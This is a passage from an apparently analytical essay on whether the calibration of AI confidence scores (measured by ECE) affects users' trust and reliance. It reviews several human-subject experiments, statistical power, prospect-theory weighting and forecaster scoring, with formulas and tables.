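Without the notice, the groups did not differ significantly on any of the three trust scales. This is not very surprising, because participants never learned which answers were right and could only compare the AI's choices with their own. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognized the problem, and most of the others thought the confidence was about right. The experiment therefore tests whether higher stated confidence makes people report more trust when they have nothing to check it against. Trust in the predictions rose slightly with stated confidence, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

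Li and colleagues called the AI well calibrated when its average confidence equaled its accuracy, which is a weaker condition than a low ECE. Individual confidence scores could differ from the average by up to 15 points. Suppose the "well-calibrated" AI had stated 55% confidence on half the photos and 85% on the other half, and had been right on 70% of each half. Both gaps between confidence and accuracy would be 15 points, so its ECE would be 0.15. An overconfident AI with the same accuracy that stated 65% and 95% would have gaps of 5 and 25 points, and therefore the same ECE. The actual scores were probably less extreme, but the experiment is still better evidence about confidence that is too high or too low on average than about ECE.

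### Reliance without a change in trust

People's behavior in that experiment changed far more than their ratings. When participants could switch to the AI's answer, they did so 40% of the time if its average confidence was 60%, and 70% of the time if it was 80%. Li and colleagues measured misuse (switching to a wrong answer) and disuse (failing to switch to a right one). Overconfidence raised misuse from 28% to 41%, and underconfidence raised disuse from 73% to 83%. The switching rate and disuse rate add up to more than 100% in the same group, so they cannot be shares of the same set of photos, and the differences between groups are more informative than the levels.

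Perhaps participants used the percentage to decide about each photo but based their opinion of the AI on something else, such as how often it agreed with them. They also rated their trust before the 30 photos on which the researchers measured reliance, which may have affected the result. Either way, a company that only surveyed its users would have concluded that the three versions were equivalent.

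Nizri and colleagues expected something like this. They thought people might find it hard to put a number on their trust, and that the correlation between a model's predictions and people's actions would be a better guide. Their correction for how people read probabilities comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, according to the function

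$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where $p$ is the stated probability, $w(p)$ the weight it carries and $\gamma$ a number that sets the strength of the distortion. At $\gamma = 1$ there is none. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, a value that other researchers had estimated for people in the United States. A stated 90% then feels like about 79%, 50% like 46%, and 10% like 17%.

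The correction needs the inverse of this function, which has no simple formula, so Nizri and colleagues use an approximation:

$$w^{-1}(p) \approx \frac{p^{1/\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{1/\gamma} + (1-p)^{1/\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The formula's reported average error is just under one percentage point over the whole range, but the error is much larger near the top. A calibrated 80% becomes 94%, where an exact inverse would give 91%. A calibrated 90% becomes 99.8%, where an exact inverse would give 97%, and from about 91% upward the formula returns slightly more than 100%. Some of the corrected forecasts shown to participants were therefore very extreme.

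Recalibration alone hardly changed the correlation between predictions and actions, which rose marginally in the rain task and fell slightly in the loan task. The recalibrated network with the correction had the highest correlation in both tasks. The difference was significant in every comparison except the one with the original network with the correction in the loan task.

This result makes it harder to argue that ECE predicts reliance. The correction deliberately makes the forecasts somewhat less calibrated, and people's actions followed those forecasts more closely than the better calibrated ones.

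The correction may work for a different reason than the one Nizri and colleagues give, because it also spreads the forecasts out, turning 20% and 80% into roughly 13% and 94%. Suppose people's ratings depend on the displayed probability plus random variation, and that both initially contribute equally. The correlation between probability and rating is then about 0.71. If the forecasts become 35% more spread out and the random variation stays the same, the correlation rises to about 0.80, even though nobody's reading of probabilities has been corrected. The control version had a significantly lower correlation, so extreme forecasts are not enough when the outcomes are random. However, the control does not measure how much extreme forecasts help when the forecaster is informative.

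The weighting function might also explain why trust did not change. Kahneman and Tversky meant it to describe how much a probability counts in a choice, not what a person believes. Someone can be sure that a forecast of 90% is right nine times out of ten and still act more cautiously than those odds seem to justify. Changing the display could then change how readily they cancel a picnic without changing their opinion of the forecaster.

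### When people find out about the miscalibration

In their second experiment, Li and colleagues gave 126 new participants "trust calibration support". Before the ten practice photos, participants had to spend at least ten seconds reading a statement that the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They got feedback after each practice photo, and after all ten they saw how accurate they and the AI had been. As in the first experiment, they got no feedback on the remaining 30 photos.

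About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognized the problem, and they trusted it less. On all three scales, the underconfident and overconfident versions scored 0.59 to 0.74 points below the calibrated one, and every difference was significant. Trust in the calibrated version was about the same as in the first experiment. This is the best evidence in these studies that calibration can affect reported trust. Overconfidence and underconfidence also lowered the ratings by similar amounts, which is consistent with how ECE penalizes both.

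I would be careful about concluding much more from it. The statement about the overconfident AI described, as an example, a system that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. It also warned that such an AI's outputs are less dependable than they seem. One survey item then asked participants whether the AI was dependable, so some of them may have repeated the warning. And because participants received the statement and the feedback together, we cannot tell from the experiment which of them lowered trust, or whether people would have reacted to the feedback alone.

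Among people using the underconfident AI, those who were told about its underconfidence trusted its predictions less than those who were not (4.42 against 4.99). This is stranger than losing trust in an overconfident AI, because these users had read that an underconfident AI is right more often than it claims, for example 90% of the time when it states 70%. That ought to make its predictions seem better than the percentages suggest. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, so that too little confidence seems like a lack of skill and too much seems like arrogance. A simpler possibility is that people who hear about one fault rate the system lower on everything. Trust in the confidence scores and trust in the predictions were fairly closely correlated in this experiment (0.65), which fits either explanation.

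Knowing that the AI was overconfident did not help people use it well. Adoption of its answers fell from 70% to 46%, well below the 59% for the calibrated AI, which was right just as often. People accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, and their accuracy gain of 8.0 points was not significantly different from the 7.2 points without that knowledge. Reported trust also predicted behavior only loosely. Its correlation with disuse had a magnitude of 0.345, so it accounted for about 12% of the variation in disuse.

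### Shifting confidence and changing what it separates

Isotonic regression can merge neighboring forecasts but never reverses their order. If the original network gave Tuesday a higher chance of rain than Wednesday, the recalibrated one will not give Wednesday the higher chance. Average confidence likewise shifted by about ten points between the versions in Li and colleagues' study. Such changes can alter ECE a lot but barely affect discrimination.

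This distinction matters for the experiment that seems most favorable to calibration. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. In a pilot, people had solved only about 26% of such puzzles on their own. After answering each puzzle, participants saw advice scripted to be right 10 times out of 20, along with a phrase in Italian indicating high, medium or low confidence. They could then change their answer, and they rated the usefulness of the advice from 1 to 4.

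The researchers called the confidence calibrated on eight puzzles and miscalibrated on seven. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice on the calibrated puzzles, but by only 2 points on the miscalibrated ones. They also rated the advice as more useful when the confidence was calibrated (2.21 versus 2.09).

But "calibrated" here meant that the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and "miscalibrated" meant the reverse. The remaining five puzzles had medium confidence. If "highly confident" stood for 80%, a system that was calibrated in the usual sense would get two out of ten confident answers wrong, and Fregosi and colleagues would count both as miscalibrated. They varied discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right advice from wrong advice. The separation was perfect on the calibrated puzzles and reversed on the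 miscalibrated ones. The confidence labels had no numbers attached, so ECE can't be calculated for either group.

The difference in accuracy is weak evidence that people notice calibration. Someone who follows confident advice and ignores the rest would do much better on the calibrated puzzles without noticing anything about the AI's reliability. The confident advice on those puzzles is right, and this person loses nothing by ignoring the rest. On the miscalibrated puzzles, the same person follows wrong advice and ignores the right advice.

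The measures of bias have a similar problem. Automation bias, people's tendency to follow wrong advice, was 0.14 for both calibrated and low-confidence advice, and 0.46 for both miscalibrated and high-confidence advice. The figures match because the two comparisons are the same: the measure uses only wrong advice, which counts as calibrated exactly when its confidence is low.

The usefulness ratings come closer to reported trust. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants could sense whether the AI's confidence matched its correctness without being told. That is possible, since the right answer to a puzzle is sometimes easy to recognize once someone points it out. But the calibrated and miscalibrated cases were different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so the puzzles may have caused some of the small difference in ratings. The difference between high-confidence advice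 (rated 2.48) and low-confidence advice (1.87) was about five times as large. The researchers note that apparent certainty may influence users more than actual reliability. Every participant used the same AI, so the experiment compares pieces of advice rather than systems.

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026; the first author is a different Li) compares the two kinds of change more directly. Its 200 participants saw an AI's guess about which color had the most dots in an animation, together with the AI's confidence, and judged whether the guess was correct. Each color had the same number of dots, so the confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time. After each of 50 trials, participants learned whether their judgment had been correct.

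In the standard version, right answers typically had a confidence of about 73% and wrong ones about 27%. An overconfident version raised these to about 88% and 50%, and an underconfident one lowered the standard values by the same amount on the researchers' scale. A fourth version reversed the confidence ratings, so high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong. Over the last ten trials, participants judged 86% of the answers correctly with the standard version, 87% with the overconfident one and 88% with the underconfident one, but only 69% with the reversed one. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of the people with the reversed version stayed at or below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

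People who get immediate feedback can learn to allow for a shift by adopting a new cut-off, such as believing the AI only when it states more than 75% confidence. The reversed version was just as informative, but many people never stopped believing that higher confidence is a good sign. Li and Steyvers did not ask how much people trusted the AI, and even their standard version was far from calibrated, since an answer given at 73% confidence was almost always right. Still, their results suggest that users can correct for a shift in their heads, which is one reason it might leave trust unchanged in the long run.

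Chatbots can differ both in how confident they sound and in how well their confidence tracks accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports on six language models that tried to pick out the answer written by a teenager. Their average stated confidence ranged from 62% to 88%, but how confident they were had little to do with whether they were right. Only Claude Fable 5 showed a significant positive correlation between the two, and it was weak (0.12). Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were significantly more confident when they were wrong. The task was unusual and probably hard, so the models may do better on other tasks. But on questions like these, a user who tries several models would mostly notice that some sound surer than others.

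### How large an effect the experiments could miss

"No significant difference" can mean that there is no difference or that the experiment was too small to find it. The usual way to tell is to work out the statistical power, which is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two groups of $n$ people and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the smallest effect that reaches this power is approximately

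$$d = 2.8\,\sqrt{2/n}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of ratings among people in the same group).

The smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, $d$, is 0.72 standard deviations with 30 people per group, as in the rain task. It is 0.67 with 35 per group, as in the loan task, and 0.61 with 42, as in Li and colleagues' study. These are large effects for psychology. If recalibration raised trust by 0.2 standard deviations, the rain experiment would have had about a 12% chance of detecting it. Nizri and colleagues would have needed about 390 people per version for an 80% chance. These figures ignore corrections for multiple comparisons, which would raise both the detectable effects and the required sample size.

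The study could therefore easily have missed a modest effect. Any effect was probably modest at most, because the forecasts before and after recalibration were similar and each participant saw only 20.

The null results still limit how large the effect is likely to be. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, trust in the calibrated AI was 0.05 points lower than in the overconfident AI. Given the spread of the ratings, the true difference probably lies between 0.38 points in favor of the overconfident AI and 0.28 points in favor of the calibrated one. In the second experiment, trust in the calibrated AI was 0.59 points higher. Miscalibration alone is therefore unlikely to lower trust as much as miscalibration with a notice and feedback does. A similar calculation is difficult for Nizri and colleagues' study because it shows trust ratings only in charts.

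Future experiments could detect smaller effects by having everyone rate both versions, because people who rate everything highly would no longer add noise to the comparison. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 196 people rated two machine-learning systems based on percentages. They rated one as more trustworthy, by 0.70 standard deviations of the differences between each person's two ratings. With that many people, this design has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 on the same measure. However, the percentages did not test calibration. Comparing versions side by side also draws attention to a difference that someone who uses only one product would probably never see, so it may exaggerate how much calibration matters in ordinary use.

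### Ranking real systems

All of these experiments compare versions of one artificial setup. No published study seems to have tested the question directly by measuring the ECE of a few dozen real systems, asking users how much they trust each one, and checking whether the two rankings agree.

Some studies come close to testing whether a better calibration score raises reported trust. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares the calibration of three language models with people's confidence in the models' answers. But it tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o on trivia, so it does not rank all three on the same task. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a preregistered experiment, lay people rated their trust in an AI that classifies skin lesions. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the AI's performance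 varied between sets. The researchers compared trust with that performance rather than with ECE. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* does compare models by ECE, but its "trust-equivalence" refers to how similar the models' confidence is, not to what users think of them. On one task the largest model had an ECE of 0.005, and the paper describes the smaller ones as dramatically worse, by 180% and 240%. Their ECEs were therefore about 0.014 and 0.017, and no user could detect differences that small.

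To test this well, a study would need many systems as well as many people. With six systems, the correlation between their calibration and trust rankings would have to be at least 0.89 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.45 for 20 systems. Thousands of extra participants would make each system's trust rating more precise but would not make up for having too few systems.

Researchers testing whether ECE predicts trust would have to choose which ECE to use, because a model's calibration can vary by task. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* found that the same models were underconfident on one task and overconfident on another. Someone who asks a chatbot about both recipes and taxes forms one opinion of it, but an ECE measured on a trivia benchmark may not reflect its calibration on either topic.

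Accuracy would be harder to control for. If the better-calibrated systems were also more accurate, users might prefer them for that reason alone, and ECE would seem to predict trust. If the most accurate systems were the worst calibrated, as Guo and colleagues found for image classifiers in 2017, the correlation could be reversed. Comparing systems of similar accuracy would help, but they would still differ in tone, speed, price and reputation. Murthy and Sanneman argue in *LLMs Need to Go Beyond Computational Confidence Metrics to Establish Trust* that confidence metrics cover only one dimension of trust. Users who rate a real product are unlikely to separate that dimension from the others.

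## What users learn from watching a system be right and wrong

People who use a system regularly see many of its answers turn out right or wrong, but they seem to react mainly to a few conspicuous errors and to how often the system is right. This experience could in principle also show them whether the system's confidence is reliable, even if they have never heard of ECE, though moderate miscalibration takes a long time to detect.

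### How many outcomes a user needs

Suppose a system gives a series of answers with 80% confidence, but only 70% of such answers are right in the long run. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a formula for how many outcomes it takes to detect a gap like this:

$$n \ge \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{|p_1-p_0|}\right)^2$$

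Here $p_0$ is the stated probability and $p_1$ the true rate of being right. The constant 1.96 allows a 5% risk of wrongly suspecting a calibrated system, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching the overconfident one. With 0.8 and 0.7, the result is

$$n \ge \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.400 + 0.84 \times 0.458}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 137.$$

A user therefore needs about 140 outcomes, or 147 with a small correction that NIST also describes.

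The number of outcomes needed depends heavily on the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. If only 60% of the answers were right, 36 outcomes would be enough, but if 75% were right, about 530 would be needed. The calculation also covers only answers given with 80% confidence. Someone who gets one such answer a day would need almost five months, and the company might have replaced the model by then.

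Few people keep records for that long. A user who looks at 20 outcomes and becomes suspicious if 12 or fewer are right would catch the 70% system only about 23% of the time. So it is not surprising that fewer than a third of Li and colleagues' participants noticed a ten-point gap when they had no help and no feedback.

Users learn much more from errors at very high confidence. A calibrated system that states 99% confidence has about a 5% chance of making even one error in its first five answers.

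These figures assume a user who counts every outcome. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which 240 people each did 30 tasks with an AI's help. After each task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future, from 0 to 100. The rating did not change in 67% of cases.

Part of the reason may be that one outcome should not change much. The researchers compared people with a benchmark that treats an initial belief $p_0$ as if it rested on $S$ earlier observations. After $c$ right answers and $f$ wrong ones, the belief should be

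$$\frac{S p_0 + c}{S + c + f}.$$

For someone who starts at 75% with $S = 10$, a right answer should raise the belief to 77% and a wrong one should lower it to 68%. Many people would not bother to move a slider by two points, so an unchanged rating does not prove that they learned nothing, as Biswas and colleagues also caution. They found that ratings were more likely to move when the outcome was further from what the person expected, which is one reason to expect confident errors to have a large effect.

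### Five confident errors

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this with their betting game. Participants judged 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, bet up to 10 cents on each judgment and then learned whether they had won. The questions had fictional premises, because people had looked up the answers when the researchers tried real ones. The system's confidence was therefore the only useful clue. The system was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence ranged from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong.

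A control group of 39 people saw only answers of this kind. Another 30 people saw ten of them, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more normal answers. On the first wrong answer, participants bet about 8 cents on average, and only 20% recognized that it was wrong. This group's average bet was 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and they judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89%. A separate analysis of each person's bets estimated that they dropped by 1.4 cents after the errors.

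The bets did not recover after the errors, averaging 5.4 cents up to question 40 and 5.3 cents after that. Yet people's judgment improved from 86% correct to 90%, close to the control group's 92%. (The lower figure of 78% probably includes the five errors.) Someone who is right 90% of the time earns an average of 0.8 cents for every extra cent they bet, so their continued caution cost them money.

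Still, participants had good reason to become suspicious. If those five answers had come from a calibrated system, the chance of all five being wrong would have been about 1 in 13,000. We can't determine from the experiment how long a sensible person should stay cautious afterwards, because participants had no way of knowing whether the fault would return.

Underconfidence also lowered bets, but less than confident errors did. Forty people saw five right answers with confidence between 10% and 40% in place of those errors, and they bet significantly less than the control group. In later questions, they earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents after the confident errors and 5.2 cents in the control group. The two kinds of miscalibration therefore differed less in their effect on earnings than on bets.

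Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute these effects to miscalibration, but the five confident errors also lowered the system's expected accuracy over all 60 answers from 70% to 64%. No group saw five extra errors with low confidence for comparison. The underconfident group is better evidence that confidence mattered, because people bet less even though five extra right answers raised the system's expected accuracy to about 73%.

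Trust also fell on the type of question where the system made no confident errors. In another version, 62 participants saw a mixture of trivia and math questions, labeled by type, with confident errors in only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. People distinguished between the types, but the drop on the unaffected type was still more than half as large. A chatbot that is badly overconfident about tax could therefore lose some trust on recipes, even if its ECE on recipe questions is excellent.

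The researchers also tried to predict individual bets. Always guessing the same amount was off by 3.2 cents on average, and using the AI's confidence reduced the error only to 2.9 cents. Adding the person's history reduced it to 2.0 cents, and a neural network that processed the whole sequence reduced it to 1.8. The most useful part of the history was how much the person had bet before. Some people bet more than others, so the improvement does not come entirely from what they had seen the system do.

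### What happened to ECE in the betting game

Dhuliawala and colleagues report nearly the same ECE for every group, from "0.28%" to "0.30%". Given the distributions they used to generate the answers, these figures make sense only as fractions, so an ECE of 0.29 means an average gap of 29 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. As percentages, they would mean the system was almost perfectly calibrated, and far better than the image classifier they give for comparison, at 5.48%.

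The table below shows the ECE calculated from those distributions for the control group and the group that saw five confident errors. Each confidence range contributes its share of answers multiplied by the average gap between confidence and accuracy in that range.

| Confidence | Control: share of answers | Control: right | Control: contribution to ECE | Five errors: share of answers | Five errors: right | Five errors: contribution to ECE |
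|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–45% | 21% | 0% | 0.070 | 20% | 0% | 0.064 |
| 45–55% | 26% | 67% | 0.045 | 24% | 67% | 0.041 |
| 55–70% | 26% | 100% | 0.098 | 24% | 100% | 0.090 |
| 70–85% | 26% | 100% | 0.059 | 28% | 85% | 0.022 |
| 85–100% | 0% | – | 0 | 4% | 0% | 0.039 |
| **ECE** | | | **0.27** | | | **0.26** |

With ten equal bins, the values are about 0.24 and 0.22. The published figures are slightly higher, perhaps because ECE estimates from small samples tend to be too high. The difference is larger for the underconfident group, where the table's method gives 0.24 and the published figure is 0.30.

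In the "calibrated" stream, every answer above 55% confidence was right and every answer below 45% was wrong, so the stream was badly calibrated. The researchers called an answer calibrated if it was right with fairly high confidence or wrong with fairly low confidence, much as Fregosi and colleagues did with their logic puzzles.

Five glaring errors did not raise ECE because the system was already underconfident in part of the stream. In the control stream, answers at 70–85% confidence were always right. Adding errors lowered accuracy in that range to 85%, which is closer to the stated confidence. This improvement in calibration almost exactly offset the effect of the new errors above 85% confidence. If the rest of the stream had been perfectly calibrated, the same five errors would have raised ECE from 0 to about 0.07.

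Discrimination changed much more. The AUROC calculated from the same distributions falls from 0.96 in the control stream to 0.88 with the five underconfident answers and 0.76 with the five confident errors. The groups' later earnings rank in the same order.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. The last two columns below come from their distributions, and the other columns come from their results.

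| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Correct judgments, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgments, after question 40 | Earnings per question | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ | 0.26 | 0.76 |
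| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ | 0.26 | 0.64 |

The drop in bets after a single error was not statistically significant. Bets fell further after three and five errors and then leveled off, while people's judgment and earnings mostly kept getting worse. ECE did not help predict any of this. AUROC looks like a better predictor, but the system's accuracy falls from 70% to about 60% over the same rows and would predict earnings about as well. Only the underconfident group lets us tell the two predictors apart, because its system became more accurate while its AUROC fell.

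### Learning what a percentage means

The dot-counting experiment showed that users can learn to correct for a consistent bias in a system's confidence. Li and Steyvers also modeled this learning. Their participants trusted the AI too much at first. They accepted 62% of the overconfident version's wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten.

Li and Steyvers describe a person's reading of a stated confidence $c$ as a perceived probability $v$:

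$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The number $b$ is baseline trust, which raises or lowers every reading, and $w$ is sensitivity to confidence. A person with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$ takes the percentages literally, while a person with a negative $w$ treats high confidence as a bad sign. At the start, participants had a $b$ of about 0.6 and a $w$ of about 0.55. They treated a stated 80% as roughly 80%, but they gave too little weight to the AI's doubts, treating a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 20% as about 46%.

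After each trial, the model compares the outcome $g$ (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the person's expectation and adjusts both numbers:

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g - v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ determine how large the adjustments are, and they differ for right and wrong answers. Suppose a new user of the overconfident AI sees an answer given at 90% confidence, thinks it is 86% likely to be right, and then learns it is wrong. With the learning rates estimated for this group (0.46 and 0.05 after errors), the next answer at 90% will seem only 77% likely to be right, and an answer at 50% will seem 56% likely instead of 65%. Most of the drop comes from a loss of baseline trust, which affects answers at every level of confidence.

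Baseline trust changed more after errors than after right answers when the AI was overconfident, and more after right answers when it was underconfident (a rate of 0.51, compared with 0.14 after errors). People therefore adjusted most after the outcomes that revealed the AI's bias. By the end, baseline trust ($b$) had fallen to −1.9 for the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 for the underconfident one.

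With the reversed AI, which was more confident when it was wrong, learners ended with an average $w$ of −2.15, so they had come to treat high confidence as a bad sign. The 44% whom Li and Steyvers classed as non-learners averaged 0.01. They had largely stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not learned to treat it as a bad one, although the average could also be near zero because people leaned in opposite directions. After an error, learners adjusted their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as non-learners did.

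None of the four versions was well calibrated, including the "standard" one. Li and Steyvers generated its confidence by drawing log-odds from a bell curve centered on 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Since the AI was right half the time, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid c)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid c)} = \left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{8}.$$

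At a stated 60%, the odds are $1.5^8$, or about 26 to 1, so the answer is right about 96% of the time. At a stated 40%, it is right about 4% of the time. Participants learned to correct for this only partly. By the end, they read a stated 60% as about 80%.

The standard version has an ECE of about 0.26, compared with 0.29 for the overconfident and underconfident versions and 0.70 for the reversed one. The reversed version, which has the highest ECE, was also the one people found hardest to use. ECE is little help in distinguishing the other three, since people did just as well with an ECE of 0.29 as with 0.26. Nobody in the experiment used an AI with a low ECE.

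The researchers separated right and wrong answers this sharply so that people could learn within 50 trials. With the overconfident AI, an answer at 50% confidence was almost certainly wrong, which a user could notice after a few examples. A gap between 80% stated confidence and 70% actual accuracy is much harder to notice, so the experiment probably makes the task look easier than it is with real systems.

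### Accuracy compared with confidence

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested which information people use when they have both accuracy and confidence. In this experiment, which Nizri and colleagues cite, 1,224 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events would want to see their date again. An AI helped them with 40 such predictions. The researchers varied three things:

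- the accuracy they claimed for the AI on earlier data (60% or 90%);
- its accuracy on the first 20 cases (55% or 95%);
- its confidence, which was always between 50% and 80% or always between 80% and 100%.

Participants got no feedback on individual cases, but after the first 20 they saw how many the AI had gotten right. Everyone then saw the same 20 further predictions from the AI, though with different confidence, and each prediction appeared with both accuracy figures. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each factor affected people in this second half.

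| | Belief that each prediction was right | Agreement with the AI | Switching to the AI's answer | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Higher claimed accuracy | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Higher observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Confidence affected what people believed about each prediction, but it had almost no effect on their actions or their reported trust. It did not raise reported trust in the first half either, before people had seen any results. The effect on belief may be exaggerated. Participants gave their own estimate right after seeing a confidence score on the same scale, from 0 to 1, and Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that they may have used the score as a starting point.

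Observed accuracy had the largest effect on people's actions and reported trust. A claim of 90% accuracy made people more willing to switch, and raised their reported trust, only if the AI had also done well on the first 20 cases. The researchers worry that people relied too heavily on such a small sample. In the most extreme case, however, people reacted reasonably, because an AI that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer of 20 cases right less than once in 10,000 attempts.

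The design also allows a test of calibration itself, although that was not its purpose. At the midpoint of each confidence range, confidence differed from accuracy by about 10 points for the AI with low confidence and 55% accuracy, about 5 points for the one with high confidence and 95% accuracy, and 30 to 35 points for the other two combinations. If people trusted calibrated systems more, high confidence should have raised trust in the accurate AI and lowered it in the inaccurate one. According to Rechkemmer and Yin's supplementary results, this interaction accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in reported trust and was not significant (p = 0.06). The interaction was even weaker for the other three measures.

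This null result is more informative than those of Nizri and colleagues or Li and colleagues because the experiment was much larger. With about 600 people on each side of the comparison, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between the better and worse calibrated versions. Participants could also see on the screen that the AI was right 55% of the time while claiming at least 80% confidence. They apparently judged the AI by its accuracy and did not penalize it further for overclaiming. However, participants could earn only a single one-dollar bonus, and people might care more about overconfidence when a wrong answer could hurt them.

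### When nobody reveals the right answer

In the betting and dot-counting experiments, participants learned the right answer within seconds, but a person who asks a chatbot about history or law may never find out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, which people in a pilot had answered correctly only 47% of the time. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

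When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%. People started out trusting the chatbot and lost that trust only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. Even with feedback, participants could learn only a limited amount from four outcomes. In the first experiment, a chatbot that was right half the time had a persuasion rate in the last conversation that did not differ significantly from either of the others.

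These chatbots were always right, always wrong or right half the time. Those differences are much larger than the one between a calibrated system and an overconfident one. If people without feedback cannot tell an adviser that is always wrong from one that is always right, they are very unlikely to notice that a system is right only 70% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

People who get no feedback on a model's accuracy may judge it against their own answers. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that their reliance depends on how often the model agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. This works if users are usually right about those cases. If they aren't, a model that shares their mistakes will seem more reliable than one that corrects them.

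The skin-lesion study, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, seems at first to show that trust follows the performance people experience. Its 418 participants saw a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the image areas that influenced the result for each lesion. The set of cases a person saw explained about 6% of the variation in their trust in the predictions and about 31% of the variation in the gap between that trust and the AI's real performance. The researchers concluded that people seemed to notice differences in quality between the sets.

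The larger figure is weak evidence for that conclusion. Suppose everyone always rated their trust at 70%, and the AI was right on 60% of the cases in one set and 90% in another. Trust would differ from accuracy by 10 points in the first set and 20 in the second. The set would explain all the variation in this difference, even though nobody had noticed how often the AI was right. The 6% does show that ratings differed between sets. But participants never learned which lesions were cancerous, so they may have been responding to the scores and maps rather than to whether the AI was right.

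The study also found no sign that trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases, although the researchers could not get reliable estimates from the case-by-case models that would have tested this. Average trust fell by about 0.2 points per case on a 100-point scale, but this decline was no longer significant once they controlled for what participants had read beforehand.

One group read beforehand that slightly rotating or blurring a photo could greatly change the AI's prediction, and also saw two worked examples. These participants trusted the predictions more than those who received no examples, by about 6 points out of 100. The warning might have made the AI seem more honest, but the examples could also have made it seem more familiar.

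## How people judge forecasters who state probabilities

The experiments with AI advisers lasted a few dozen trials, and participants had never used the system before. People have had much longer to get used to weather services, statistical offices and human experts who say how uncertain they are. Research on these forecasters rarely varies calibration while holding everything else fixed, so it can't show directly whether a lower ECE increases trust, but it shows which features of a stated probability people react to.

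### The appeal of extreme forecasts

Yates and colleagues (1996), in *Good probabilistic forecasters*, studied how the people who use probability forecasts judge them, and found reliable and important differences from how statisticians score them. Keren and Teigen (2001) described one of these differences in *Why is p = .90 better than p = .70?*, which argues that lay people prefer definitive predictions.

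People who seem to prefer overconfident forecasters can be making a sensible choice. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Ana always forecasts either 70% or 30%, and she is on the right side of 50% on 70 days out of 100. Her ECE is 0 and her Brier score is 0.21. Ben says 90% or 10% and is on the right side on 80 days. He is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.10, but his Brier score is better (0.17), and he is the better guide for anyone who has to guess whether it will rain. Cal also says 90% or 10% but is on the right side on only 70 days. His ECE is 0.20 and his Brier score is 0.25, which is no better than saying 50% every day.

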